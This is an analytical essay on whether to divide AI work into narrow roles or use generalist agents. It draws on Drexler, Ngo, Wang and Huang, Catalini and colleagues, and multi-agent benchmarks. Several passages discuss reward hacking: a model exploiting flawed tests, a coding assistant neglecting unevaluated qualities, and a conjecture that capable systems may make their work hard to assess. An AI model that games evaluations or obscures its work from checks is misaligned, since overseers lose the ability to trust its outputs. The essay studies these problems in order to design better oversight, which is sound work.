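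Drexler's main example is translation, which he calls "a bounded, episodic, sequence-to-sequence task". The job ends once the system has translated the text it was given. A good translator may need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology. But Drexler argues that if developers optimize the system for both quality and efficiency, it will apply that knowledge only to translating, without forming plans for the world.

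He maintains that "bounded task objectives can be described and circumscribed", and that a system can stay focused on a task even if nobody has specified it formally. His argument about testing relies on separating development from use. A translation service doesn't need the machinery for building translation services, so it can stay fixed while customers use it, and testers can examine the same product that customers will get. Such products "lend themselves to extensive pre-deployment testing and validation". Developers also decide what computing resources each component has and which other components it can communicate with. They can therefore understand much about how the whole system works even if they can't interpret the neural networks inside it.

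Drexler wants to avoid systems with open-ended goals, whereas Holmström and Milgrom wanted to keep workers from neglecting the unrewarded parts of their jobs. A service without long-term goals can still do its job badly. For example, a translator rewarded only for accuracy may ignore tone. Drexler's view that strong optimization constrains a system to its task fits poorly with later experiments in which training on insecure code changed a model's answers to unrelated questions.

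The argument about testing works well for a translator, but less well for a collection of services, because testing each service doesn't test how they work together. Drexler says that his approach mitigates the problem of controlling advanced AI but doesn't solve it, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among services.

### Who combines the services

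Under this proposal, some services coordinate others. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the idea with Drexler several times, doubted that coordination could stay bounded. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single unified agent.

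A coordinator that handles unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. It would also have to carry out complicated plans over long periods and monitor their progress. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Even if each narrow service were safe, the coordinator would be much like the agent the proposal was meant to avoid.

Ngo also doubts that many tasks divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the comments. He accepts that advanced AI may consist of modules, but he expects designs to do worse if people must specify, or even understand, their modules and interfaces than if training discovers them. And if many services need the same abilities, it may be cheaper to build one system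 that has them all. The developers who train specialists and then distil them into one model provide some support for this, although their customers can still put the unified model in a narrow role.

Drexler's translation example gives part of an answer. If a translator can have broad knowledge and a bounded task, so can a planner that proposes a plan to a person and then stops. Ngo guesses that Drexler would also divide the coordinator into bounded services. One might draw up plans, another estimate their costs and a third monitor progress. In that case, Ngo says, their real disagreement is about whether a divided coordinator could compete with a unified one.

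This reply addresses the fear that broad knowledge leads to broad ambitions better than it addresses the difficulty of checking. A person who approves a plan for a year's work may not find out for a year whether it was any good. Dividing a job also creates the new job of making the pieces fit, which includes questions that nobody asks about the individual pieces. In the invoice example, someone has to notice that two correct readings refer to the same debt. An employer who splits a job to get checkable parts may end up with a coordinating job that is harder to check than the original.

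### How the number of qualities grows

Wang and Huang try to count what needs checking. Their model has five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers only *K* of the *N* dimensions.
3. The AI system responds to the evaluation.
4. Its total effort is limited.
5. The number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools it can use.

They also assume that the system behaves as if it gave each quality an effective weight. Let *w* be what a quality is worth to the principal, *r* its weight in the evaluation, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, how far the evaluation drives behaviour rather than the principal's own aims. The effective weight is λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for a quality that the evaluation covers and (1 − λ)*w* for one it omits. The *distortion index* is the effective weight divided by *w*. It is always lowest, at 1 − λ, for qualities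 that the evaluation omits.

Suppose a coding assistant's programs should pass their tests, come with clear explanations and be easy to maintain. Each quality is worth 1, and λ is ½. The evaluation gives the tests a weight of 3 and the explanations a weight of 1, and omits maintainability. The indices are 2, 1 and ½. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the best use of three units of effort is one unit each, for a total value of 3. The assistant instead spends 2.29 units on tests, 0.57 on explanations and 0.14 on maintainability, for a total value of 2.65.

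The index correctly identifies maintainability as the most neglected quality. But Wang and Huang state that a covered quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1, which isn't generally true. The explanation has an index of exactly 1 and gets little more than half the effort it should, because the tests take so much of the shared budget. Raising its evaluation weight to 1.2 lifts its index to 1.1, but the explanation still gets only 0.66 units. It would need an index of about 1.5 to get its full unit. The index is more useful for ranking equally valuable qualities than for predicting which ones are above their ideal level.

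Wang and Huang see a practical advantage over the economics of human work, because a developer can calculate the index before releasing a system. With a reward model, the developer can measure how much the score changes when each quality changes. But the true values have to come from experts or users, and the calculation can't include a quality that nobody has thought of.

Their fifth axiom leads to the result that matters most for narrow roles. Each tool adds at least one quality, such as whether the system uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more, such as whether the result of a search is a suitable input for a calculation. With *T* tools, and a fraction α of all pairs interacting,

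*N* ≥ *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2.

Connecting another tool to a system costs roughly the same each time, but testing how it interacts with the existing tools costs more each time because there are more of them. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. Suppose half of all pairs of tools interact and a firm pays for five checks per tool. With 10 tools, there are at least 32.5 qualities to check, counting one for each tool and one for each interacting pair, and the firm can check them all. With 100 tools, there are at least 2,575, and it can check no more than 19% of them.

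This result depends on α staying constant. If each tool interacts with only four others, however many tools there are, the formula gives 3*T* qualities, and five checks per tool are always enough. Wang and Huang argue that a system whose tools never interact would be no better than several single-tool systems. This is a good reason to think that some pairs interact, but not that a fixed share of them do.

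They also conclude that reward hacking grows without limit as coverage falls, but the earlier result their proof cites for this shows only that incomplete coverage causes some distortion, not that less coverage causes more. In their model, evaluating nothing causes no distortion, because every quality then has the weight (1 − λ)*w* and stays in proportion to the others, as it would for a willing worker on a fixed wage.

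Suppose there are many equally valuable qualities, with an index of 2 for those the evaluation covers and ½ for the rest. Under the same square-root rule, the loss compared with the ideal is 14% when the evaluation covers half the qualities, 20% when it covers a fifth, and only 4% when it covers 1%. The loss can keep growing if the developer puts more weight on each remaining check as coverage falls. But the count better supports the conclusion that someone with few checks will miss most mistakes, whether or not the checks caused them.

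Wang and Huang report no experiments. They suggest giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

### Fifty tools in one system or five

Dividing the tools among several systems appears to avoid this growth. Wang and Huang don't consider this option, so the figures below are a separate calculation from their formula. They are for 50 tools, with half of all pairs interacting.

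| Arrangement | Qualities within systems | Qualities between systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system with 50 tools | 662.5 | 0 | 662.5 |
| Five systems with 10 tools each | 162.5 | 500 | 662.5 |
| Five systems, with interacting tools grouped together as far as possible | 275 | 387.5 | 662.5 |
| Five systems that exchange only one kind of message in each direction, with one check for each | 162.5 | 20 | 182.5 |

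Fifty tools form 1,225 pairs, and half of those pairs interact. Dividing the tools equally among five systems puts only 225 pairs inside the systems and 1,000 between them, but it doesn't reduce the number of interactions.

If the firm again pays for five checks per tool, it has 250 checks, which cover 38% of the qualities in a single system. After the split, 162.5 checks cover every quality inside the five systems, and the remaining 87.5 cover 17.5% of the qualities between them. The firm can truthfully report that it has fully tested each system, but it has checked only 38% of the qualities of the whole.

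If half of all pairs interact, careful grouping helps, but 387.5 interactions still cross the boundaries between systems even when every pair inside a system interacts. Grouping can keep all interactions inside the systems if they make up no more than 18% of pairs and fall into five separate clusters. The benefit of splitting therefore depends on the structure of the work, as it did in factories that couldn't separate speed from care.

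Interfaces can remove interactions. In the last row, each system can send each of the others only one kind of message, and one check on each kind is enough to catch any problem between them. For example, if the invoice-reading system sends the payment system only an amount and an account number, nothing else about how it reads invoices can affect the payment system.

But a restricted interface can block information that the next system needs. A payment system that receives only amounts and accounts can't distinguish a duplicate invoice from a second order at the same price. Adding the invoice number to the message would let it catch the duplicate, but the designer has to think of the problem first. The 20 checks are therefore a best case, in which someone has already worked out all the information each system needs about the others.

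### What combining outputs can repair

Combining several outputs can also produce something better than any of them. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* examines what a designer can gain by giving copies of one model different instructions and combining their answers. It proves that the combination must work in at least one of three ways to produce results that no single instruction could.

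Combining the outputs of several copies of a model may overcome a limit on what one copy can do. Suppose a model can't list good papers on a topic without adding some irrelevant ones. One prompt produces good papers plus irrelevant economics papers, and another produces good papers plus irrelevant biology papers. If the designer keeps only the titles that appear on both lists, just the good papers remain. This works because the two copies made different mistakes, and a reference that both had invented would have stayed on the list.

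Combining outputs may also produce a mixture that no single prompt can. In one experiment, the researchers wanted a reading list with both complexity theory and macroeconomics, but they could prompt GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only with the broader topics of computer science theory and economics. When they merged one list on each broad topic, about 43% of the titles were on complexity theory and 47% on macroeconomics. The closest they could get with a single prompt was 74% on complexity theory and none on macroeconomics. But when the prompt could name the narrower topics, one copy of the model produced about half of each, so dividing the work had been needed only because the prompts were too broad.

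The third way is less intuitive. Limiting a model's outputs can make it easier to get outputs right at the limit, which the designer can then combine into one that isn't at the limit. In the experiment, the researchers wanted papers on deep learning in general, without the older methods specific to language or vision. They asked for language papers that excluded vision, and for vision papers that excluded language. Of the titles on both lists, 87% were on deep learning and none were on the older methods. Of the titles from the best single prompt, 83% were on deep learning and 11% were on older language methods.

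If the model has no limits on what it can produce, keeping only what several outputs have in common adds nothing. Merging different outputs can still help, because instructions can be imprecise however capable the model is.

These results partly answer Ngo's objection, since a rule as simple as merging two lists requires no broad understanding of the world. But the researchers chose both the rule and a task where it makes sense. Merging a payment with an invoice reading, for example, would produce nothing useful. The copies also worked side by side on the same task, so the experiments don't test what happens when one system depends on another's output.

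### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Even when someone knows what to check, it may cost too much. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI agents can do more and more tasks but people have limited time to verify the results. Each task has two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / expertise

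Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling, and years for an investment in a new company. Experts can often judge sooner than others whether work will turn out well, but they cost more. If an expert is twice as effective as a beginner and earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

A firm automates a task when an AI agent can do it for less than a worker's wage, and it can afford to verify the work when verification fits its budget for that task. These two conditions give four kinds of task, with the names that Catalini and colleagues use.

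| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI agents can do it cheaply** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **AI agents cannot do it cheaply** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the model, only verified work from AI agents counts as productive, so if people can verify 40% of it, 100 units of AI labour add 40 units to the economy's capacity. A firm may still deploy the other 60 units because it keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. Firms in the model spend more on verification when they are liable for more of the harm and when they deploy more AI agents.

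Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that AI agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This is a poor summary of the danger because it doesn't reflect how much the two shares overlap. Suppose AI agents can do 60 of 100 tasks cheaply and people can afford to check 60. The gap is zero, but if only 20 tasks are in both groups, AI agents can cheaply do 40 tasks that nobody can afford to check.

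Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen as computing power grows. This conclusion follows partly from their formula for the cost of verification, which doesn't include computing power, so more computing makes doing the work cheaper but not checking it. Automation may also remove the entry-level work through which people learn to check. They recommend tools that would help people verify more, such as better monitoring and simulated practice, and large enough gains from these could keep the gap from growing.

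In this model, splitting a job helps if the parts have shorter feedback times than the whole. A company that builds a booking system can test each component in seconds, but may need months to find out whether hotels can run their business on the finished system. The components belong in the Safe Industrial Zone and the finished system in the Runaway Risk Zone. Suppliers who are liable only for their own components have little reason to pay for checking the finished system, so the buyer has to check it or accept it unchecked.

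*Seeing real value from AI*, by Murray, reports that Catalini uses the flash crash of 2010 as an example of hidden risk. Complex automated systems in financial markets failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time. The crash shows that such failures can surprise the people responsible for the systems, though we can't estimate from one crash how often collections of AI services will fail.

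### Rubrics and AI graders

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, such as whether an essay has a clear thesis and deals with objections. An AI grader can apply one to thousands of essays at little cost. If graders can measure work that previously couldn't be measured, they weaken one of the main reasons for narrow roles. If a developer could reward a model for its explanations as well as for passing tests, it would have less need to guard against the model neglecting the explanations. Similarly, trucking companies apparently gave drivers broader jobs once computers recorded their stops.

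In the earlier example, the coding assistant's work was worth 2.65 when the evaluation ignored maintainability. If the developer adds an accurate grader for maintainability with a weight of 1, the value rises to 2.83. If the grader instead rewards length instead of maintainability, the assistant spends effort on useless extra text, and the value falls to 2.58. This is worse than having no grader because the extra text takes effort away from all the real qualities. Wang and Huang list unnecessary length among the known effects of flawed evaluation.

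They also argue that a single overall grade can't solve the problem, because one number covers only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the grader. But in their own model, the principal's objective is one number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. A grader that always reported that sum would be a perfect basis for rewards. Training depends on whether the grade gives each quality its proper weight, not on how many numbers the grader reports. Separate scores still help a person find out what went wrong.

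A rubric makes some of those weights explicit, but like any other check, it can leave things out. Drexler hoped AI systems could fill such gaps by learning to predict human approval from books, news, law and other records of what people think. He suggested these predictions could supply common-sense limits for other services. Training a system to satisfy such a predictor would still reward answers that the predictor wrongly expects people to approve of.

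For this reason, a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers does not reliably predict its accuracy during training. In the earlier example of a model that could exploit flawed tests, a grader fooled only by the exploits would have misgraded 1% of programs before training and 91% after strong optimization. Developers therefore need to compare grades with careful human judgements of the trained model's outputs, especially those with the highest grades.

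Graders can also share the faults of the systems they grade. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error. One grader might catch 80 of them and miss 20, while a grader with the same mistaken assumptions as the system that wrote the reports might miss 80. In both cases, the user sees a report that has passed a check. Murray describes Catalini's concern that checking by an AI with the same faults creates a false sense of confidence.

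The reading-list experiments in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* used GPT-4o-mini both to write the lists and to assign each title to a topic. The grader saw only the titles, and the researchers note that its answers reflect how a title looks, not what the paper is about. This was adequate for an experiment on the apparent mix of topics, but the same grader would be a bad check on a real bibliography, because an invented title can look relevant.

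Wang and Huang suggest that more capable models may be harder to grade because they produce longer and more complicated outputs, which a fixed evaluation captures less well. They also conjecture that above some level of ability, a system would gain more by making its work hard to assess than by improving it. The principal could then be worse off with a more capable system. They say they haven't proved this.

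Catalini and colleagues treat any check that becomes measurable as part of the work itself. Once a unit test can confirm a result, a machine can do the checking, and people are left with the unusual cases that no existing measure covers. On this view, better graders expand what AI agents can do without removing the need for human checks.

If a grader's errors were only random, a developer could use it to reward a broad range of work, which would weaken the case for narrow roles. A grader that consistently rewards the wrong thing has the same fault as the help desk's ticket count. Giving the work its own model would protect it from rewards for other tasks, but not from the faulty grader.

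Graders may be more useful between systems than inside them. The two systems in the invoice example already have exact checks, but neither check can detect a duplicate. An AI grader that compares all the payments with the original invoices could find one, even if nobody had thought to include an invoice number in the messages. The grader would need both systems' records, so the company would have to give it broader access than either system has.

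## When a narrow AI role is worth its extra cost

The company that paid an invoice twice could add a grader that sees both systems' records, or it could give the whole job to one generalist. The choice depends on what each design costs per job and what a mistake costs. A narrow design is worth choosing when

fall in undetected failures × loss per failure > rise in cost per job.

The right-hand side includes the cost of running the stages, handing work from one to the next, checking it, and redoing anything that fails.

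### An invented example

In this example with made-up numbers, a generalist costs 1.00 per job, and 4% of its jobs contain a failure that nobody detects. A pipeline divides the same job among three narrow stages. Running the stages costs 1.05, the two hand-offs cost 0.20 and the checks cost 0.35, for a total of 1.60. Each stage lets through an error in 0.5% of jobs, and each hand-off adds an error in another 0.5%, so about 2.5% of jobs fail undetected.

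The pipeline costs more than the generalist by 0.60 times the generalist's price per job, and it avoids 1.5 failures per 100 jobs. It is therefore worth using only if a failure costs more than 0.60 / 0.015 = 40 times the generalist's price for a job. If the generalist charges 10 cents to read an invoice, the threshold is $4, which a duplicate payment would easily exceed. If the generalist charges $50 for a market report, the threshold is $2,000.

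Changing one number at a time shows how sensitive the answer is.

| Change | Extra cost per job | Failures avoided per 100 jobs | Loss per failure at which the pipeline starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.5 | 40 |
| Pipeline costs 1.30 instead of 1.60 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Generalist fails in 3% of jobs instead of 4% | 0.60 | 0.5 | 120 |
| Hand-off errors double, from 1% to 2% in total | 0.60 | 0.5 | 120 |
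| Stage errors fall from 1.5% to 0.5% in total | 0.60 | 2.5 | 24 |

If the generalist's failure rate falls to 2.5%, the pipeline is never worth its extra cost, however expensive failures are. The case for the pipeline depends on a small difference between two low failure rates, which is hard to measure. A company would have to audit about 2,200 jobs under each design to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 4% from 2.5% at the usual significance level, and the audits would have to be careful enough to find failures that its ordinary checks miss.

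Setup costs also raise the break-even loss. If the three stages cost 60,000 to build, that adds 0.60 per job over 100,000 jobs and doubles the break-even loss from 40 to 80. Over a million jobs, the break-even loss rises only to 44.

The rule assumes that a failure costs the same under both designs, but an unrestricted system can do more damage. If the generalist's failures cost 60 on average and the pipeline's cost 30 because each stage has limited access, the expected loss falls from 2.40 to 0.75 per job. That saving of 1.65 exceeds the pipeline's extra cost of 0.60. Limiting tools may therefore help more by reducing the damage from each failure than by preventing failures.

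A buyer should also compare the pipeline with spending the same extra money on checking the generalist's work. A reviewer that costs 0.30 per job and catches half the failures would raise the generalist's cost to 1.30 and leave undetected failures in 2% of jobs, which is both cheaper and more reliable than the pipeline. If the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the generalist and catches only a fifth of the failures, 3.2% of jobs still have undetected failures, and the pipeline is the best of the three options once a failure costs more than about 43.

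### Hand-offs and idle skill

The example takes the number of stages as given. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how a firm would choose that number when people and AI share the work. In the model, production consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step, or an AI system can attempt it while a person checks each attempt until one succeeds. If each check takes time *t* and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the expected checking time is *t*/*q*.

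The firm can also let AI do several consecutive steps and have a person check only the last output. For this *chain*, *t* is the time needed to check the last step, and *q* is the product of the steps' success probabilities. In one of their examples, a person needs 25 units of time for the first step and 6 for the second, while AI with checking needs 4.4 for the third. These are the faster options for each step taken separately, and they total 35.4 units. A chain of all three steps takes only 15.6 because the person no longer does or checks the first two, even though AI succeeds at the middle step just 30% of the time.

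The same formula shows when intermediate checks are worthwhile. Suppose AI does three steps, each with the same success rate, and every check takes one unit of time. Checking after every step takes the least time if the success rate is below 50%. Above about 62%, checking only at the end is fastest. At 90%, checking only at the end takes an expected 1.4 units, compared with 3.3 for checking after every step. As AI becomes more reliable, the fastest arrangement in this model therefore has fewer checkpoints and longer stretches of unsupervised work.

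But this conclusion assumes that the final check catches every failure. In Demirer and colleagues' own example, a data scientist reads a report without having reviewed the data and analysis behind it. A report based on the wrong data can still read well. Their model accounts for repeated attempts but not for the loss from errors that pass the check, and preventing that loss is the main reason to add intermediate checks.

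In the long run, the firm also decides how to group tasks into jobs. A worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, and the firm pays it for every minute of the job:

cost of a job = total skill × (working time + hand-off time).

Adding a task to a job means paying for skills the worker doesn't use while doing that task. A professor who wipes the board, for example, still earns a professor's wage. Splitting the job saves that money but adds a hand-off, because someone would have to fetch a cleaner in the middle of the lecture.

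Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. A hand-off takes 3 units of time after the first task and 0.5 after the second. The first two cost columns below follow their example. The last two apply the same formula to two possible effects of AI and keep the original hand-off times.

| Jobs | No hand-off cost | With hand-offs | AI cuts the skill for task 1 from 3 to 1 | AI cuts the time for task 2 from 2 to 0.5 |
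|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | **9** | 18.5 | **10.5** | 17 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together | 16 | **18** | 11 | **12** |
| Tasks 2 and 3 together | 15 | 24 | 16 | 19.5 |
| One job | 30 | 30 | 20 | 21 |

Full specialization is cheapest without hand-off costs, but once those costs are included, the firm combines the first two tasks to avoid the long hand-off between them. If AI does the first task and leaves only simple checking, that hand-off takes up a lower-paid worker's time, and three separate jobs become cheapest again. If AI shortens the second task instead, the firm pays for less unused skill in the combined job, and the combined job's advantage over separate jobs grows from 0.5 to 5.

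Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether AI will broaden or narrow jobs. Their data support the short-run part of the model. AI tends to do neighbouring steps, and it does a given step more often when it also does the steps around it. They did not test the part about job boundaries because firms have not had enough time to reorganize.

The economic model is about people's jobs, but idle skill has a close parallel in AI. A buyer who uses a large AI model to copy an amount from an invoice pays for its unused knowledge of chemistry and law with every word. The parallel is weaker for hand-offs, which use computing instead of an expert's time. It is also weaker for the cost of adding skills, because the economic model adds up the cost of each skill as if the skills had nothing in common. In AI training, learning one skill often improves another, so a broad AI model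 can cost less than the total cost of developing each skill separately.

### One AI agent against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in a study led by researchers at Google, measured how dividing work among AI agents affects results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In one kind of team, a coordinator directed the other agents. In another, the agents debated as equals, and a third combined coordination with debate. In the simplest kind, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same allowance of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

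| Task | Success rate of one AI agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but the effect varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one AI agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting an object, by contrast, took a single AI agent three moves: look up the recipe, place the material and craft. Teams given this task assigned one member to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used up their allowance on messages.

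Teams also needed more turns of reasoning. A single AI agent averaged 7.2 turns, a team with a coordinator 27.7, and a team that combined a coordinator with debate 44.3. Kim and colleagues also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the coordinated team. These can't be literal counts, since a trial used about 4,800 tokens and fewer than half of trials succeeded. The ratio of about three to one may still be informative, but it is hard to reconcile with equal token allowances, so the number of turns is the safer measure of the extra work.

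They also report that, for teams that combined a coordinator with debate, each 1% gain in success cost about $0.008 with OpenAI's models, $0.012 with Google's and $0.024 with Anthropic's. If these are percentage points per trial, one additional success costs $0.80, $1.20 or $2.40. Many business failures cost more than that, so price is seldom a reason to avoid teams where they help. The greater risk is paying for a team on a task where it makes the results worse.

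Hand-off errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a coordinator and 12.4% with a coordinator plus debate. Some of these errors may not have spoiled the final result, but raising the rate in the invented pipeline from 1% to even 1.8% would increase its break-even loss from 40 to about 86.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams of AI agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The evidence for this threshold is tentative because the 260 results come from only six sets of tasks, and the statistical interaction behind the threshold is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for that. Office tasks are also an exception, since the best teams did slightly better than a single agent there even though the single agent already did well. The 260 results include no models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5,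 though Kim and colleagues report that which arrangements worked better than others stayed consistent for frontier models outside that set.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) explains why dividing work can lose information. When one AI agent summarizes the full context of a problem for another, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the context did. An ideal reasoner with the full context could do anything the second agent can do, by writing the same summary and continuing from there. But real models use long or noisy contexts badly, so a good summary can help in practice.

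Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts, and gave one AI agent and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for thinking. They conclude that the single agent did at least as well as the best team, except at the smallest allowance. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a pair that debated and 37.6% for a sequence of workers. In some cases a team did better. With 500 tokens, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% as a sequence on one set of questions. They found that Google's controls on thinking did not reliably enforce equal allowances, which may have favoured the teams.

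Splitting a long job into stages can reduce token costs. According to *ACEM* (2026), a model for estimating the cost of AI software engineering, one task can trigger 5 to 30 calls to a language model, and each call resends the accumulated history. Suppose every call adds 1,000 tokens to that history. Thirty calls in one conversation then process 465,000 tokens, while three stages of ten calls, each starting with no history, process 165,000. If the second and third stages also resend a 5,000-token summary with every call, the total rises to 265,000, still 43% less than the single conversation. *ACEM* also warns that coordination can multiply token use without a matching gain in quality, so the saving depends on short messages and stages that don't need each other's history.

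These comparisons measure the effects of dividing work, but not all the effects of narrow roles. The agents in Kim and colleagues' teams differed in their instructions and sometimes in model size, but none was trained specifically for its role. The experiments also didn't test whether restricting tools would limit the damage from a mistake.

### Small specialists against large generalists

A pipeline doesn't have to cost more than a generalist if its stages use small models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that most calls an AI agent makes are repetitive and narrow, such as extracting a date or filling in a form, and that a small model can handle them. It estimates that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. A company could record the calls its AI agents make, group them by type, and train a specialist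 model for each type on 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

This is a position paper, not a trial. Its contact address is at NVIDIA, which makes several of the small models and some of the software the paper cites in support. However, the paper states that the views are its authors' own.

In the invented example, using models at a twentieth of the original price would cut the cost of running the pipeline's stages from 1.05 to about 0.05, and its total cost from 1.60 to 0.60. The pipeline would then be cheaper than the generalist, and if its failure rate stayed at 2.5%, it would be better however much a failure costs. But if the small models raised the failure rate to 5%, the pipeline would save 0.40 per job and cause one more failure per 100 jobs than the generalist, so it would be worth using only where a failure costs *less* than 40.

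*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* accepts one strong objection to specialist models, which is that they are harder to keep busy. A generalist can serve many customers on the same machines, while a specialist sits idle until its one kind of task comes in. A specialist that is 20 times cheaper at full load loses its whole advantage if its machine is busy only 5% of the time and the generalist's is always busy. The company also has to pay people to maintain the specialist. The paper expects these costs to fall but leaves open whether specialists are cheaper overall.

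Published comparisons can leave out other costs that matter to the break-even rule. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) studies teams that mix weak and strong models, and calculates cost by multiplying the tokens each model reads and writes by relative prices. This figure excludes calls to evaluators and the work of finding a good combination of models. That is reasonable for comparing the running costs of finished systems, but a buyer who relies on evaluators has to add the cost of calling them.

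Kim and colleagues found little benefit from mixing models of different strengths in a small experiment on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only strong models. The strength of the workers also mattered more than the strength of the coordinator, which is evidence against trying to save money by putting a strong model in charge of cheap ones. But the weak models weren't specially trained for their roles, so the result doesn't apply directly to well-trained specialists.

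*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, including judgements that affect safety. This is almost the reverse of the invented example, which reserved the narrow design for jobs where failures would do serious damage. Small specialists suit routine work because they are cheap, but the reason to use narrow roles for dangerous work is that they allow more checks and can be given fewer permissions. A company can follow both recommendations by putting a large generalist model in a narrow role for the dangerous work.

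More abstract evidence comes from a simulation by Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*. Groups of simple search programs, not language models, tried to solve 30 mathematical problems together. "Specialist" programs could interpret few of the others' actions, while "generalists" could interpret many.

When each program could search a wide range of options at every step, groups of eight specialists scored 6.7% higher than groups of eight generalists, because considering the other programs' choices made each generalist's search too complicated. When programs could change their choices only slightly, generalists scored 7.3% higher because information about the other programs helped them find the right direction. At search ranges between these two, specialists found better solutions but took 76 steps,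 compared with 59 for generalists. Meluso and colleagues also found that generalists did better on problems that required coordination, while specialists with a few generalists to mediate did better on problems with conflicting aims. The simulation gives a reason to expect that neither type is always better, but its percentages can't be used to choose between language models, and its specialists differ from its generalists in what they can interpret, not in how well they do a task.

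### Three designs compared

The three most relevant combinations of model and role are separate specialist models that each have a narrow role, one generalist that fills several narrow roles, and one generalist without role restrictions.

| Benefit | Separate specialists in narrow roles | One generalist in several narrow roles | One unrestricted generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding checkable work leaves other work unaffected | Yes, unless a developer later distils the models into one | No | No |
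| Someone can check each stage | Yes | Yes | Only if it produces usable intermediate results |
| Limited tools reduce the damage from mistakes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One stage is likely to notice another's mistakes | Sometimes | Less often, because the stages share blind spots | Rarely |
| Skills from one task help with another | Only if training included both | Yes | Yes |
| One system sees the whole job | No | No | Yes |

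Dividing work among narrow AI roles brings the benefit Holmström and Milgrom sought from dividing jobs, such as the increase from $24 to $26 a day in the machine example, only if each role has its own specialist model. If copies of one model fill the roles, a reward for work in one role changes the weights used in all of them.

A company that buys a finished model can still check each stage and withhold tools, whether or not the stages share weights. It can therefore get most of the practical benefits of narrow roles without training several models, although it still has to pay for hand-offs and checks. Separate weights are worth the extra cost mainly to someone who trains models and has reason to fear that a strong reward will harm other work, or to a company with enough routine work to make full use of a cheap specialized model.

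An unrestricted generalist lacks most of these benefits but can detect that two invoices are for the same debt. It is the natural choice when the whole job can be checked reliably, or when its parts depend on each other so closely that any summary leaves out something important.

A company can avoid some of the cost of dividing a job by using one AI agent that chooses from a library of skills. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that such a system can come close to the performance of a team of agents with far fewer tokens and less delay. It works less well when the library has too many easily confused skills, though sorting them into a hierarchy helps. A library by itself doesn't restrict which tools the agent can use, so a company that wants the protection of a narrow role has to enforce permissions for each skill separately.

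### Who pays for an undetected failure

The break-even rule leads to a different result when the buyer bears only part of the loss. Suppose a failure in the invented example costs 100, with the buyer bearing 25 and its customers the rest.

| | Price per job | Expected loss to the buyer | Expected loss to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Pipeline | 1.60 | 0.63 | 1.88 | 4.10 |

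The pipeline leaves everyone as a group better off by 0.90 per job. But the buyer chooses the generalist, because it pays 2.00 in total with the generalist and 2.23 with the pipeline. It would choose the pipeline only if it bore more than 40% of the loss. In Catalini and colleagues' model, firms likewise check more when they are liable for more of the harm.

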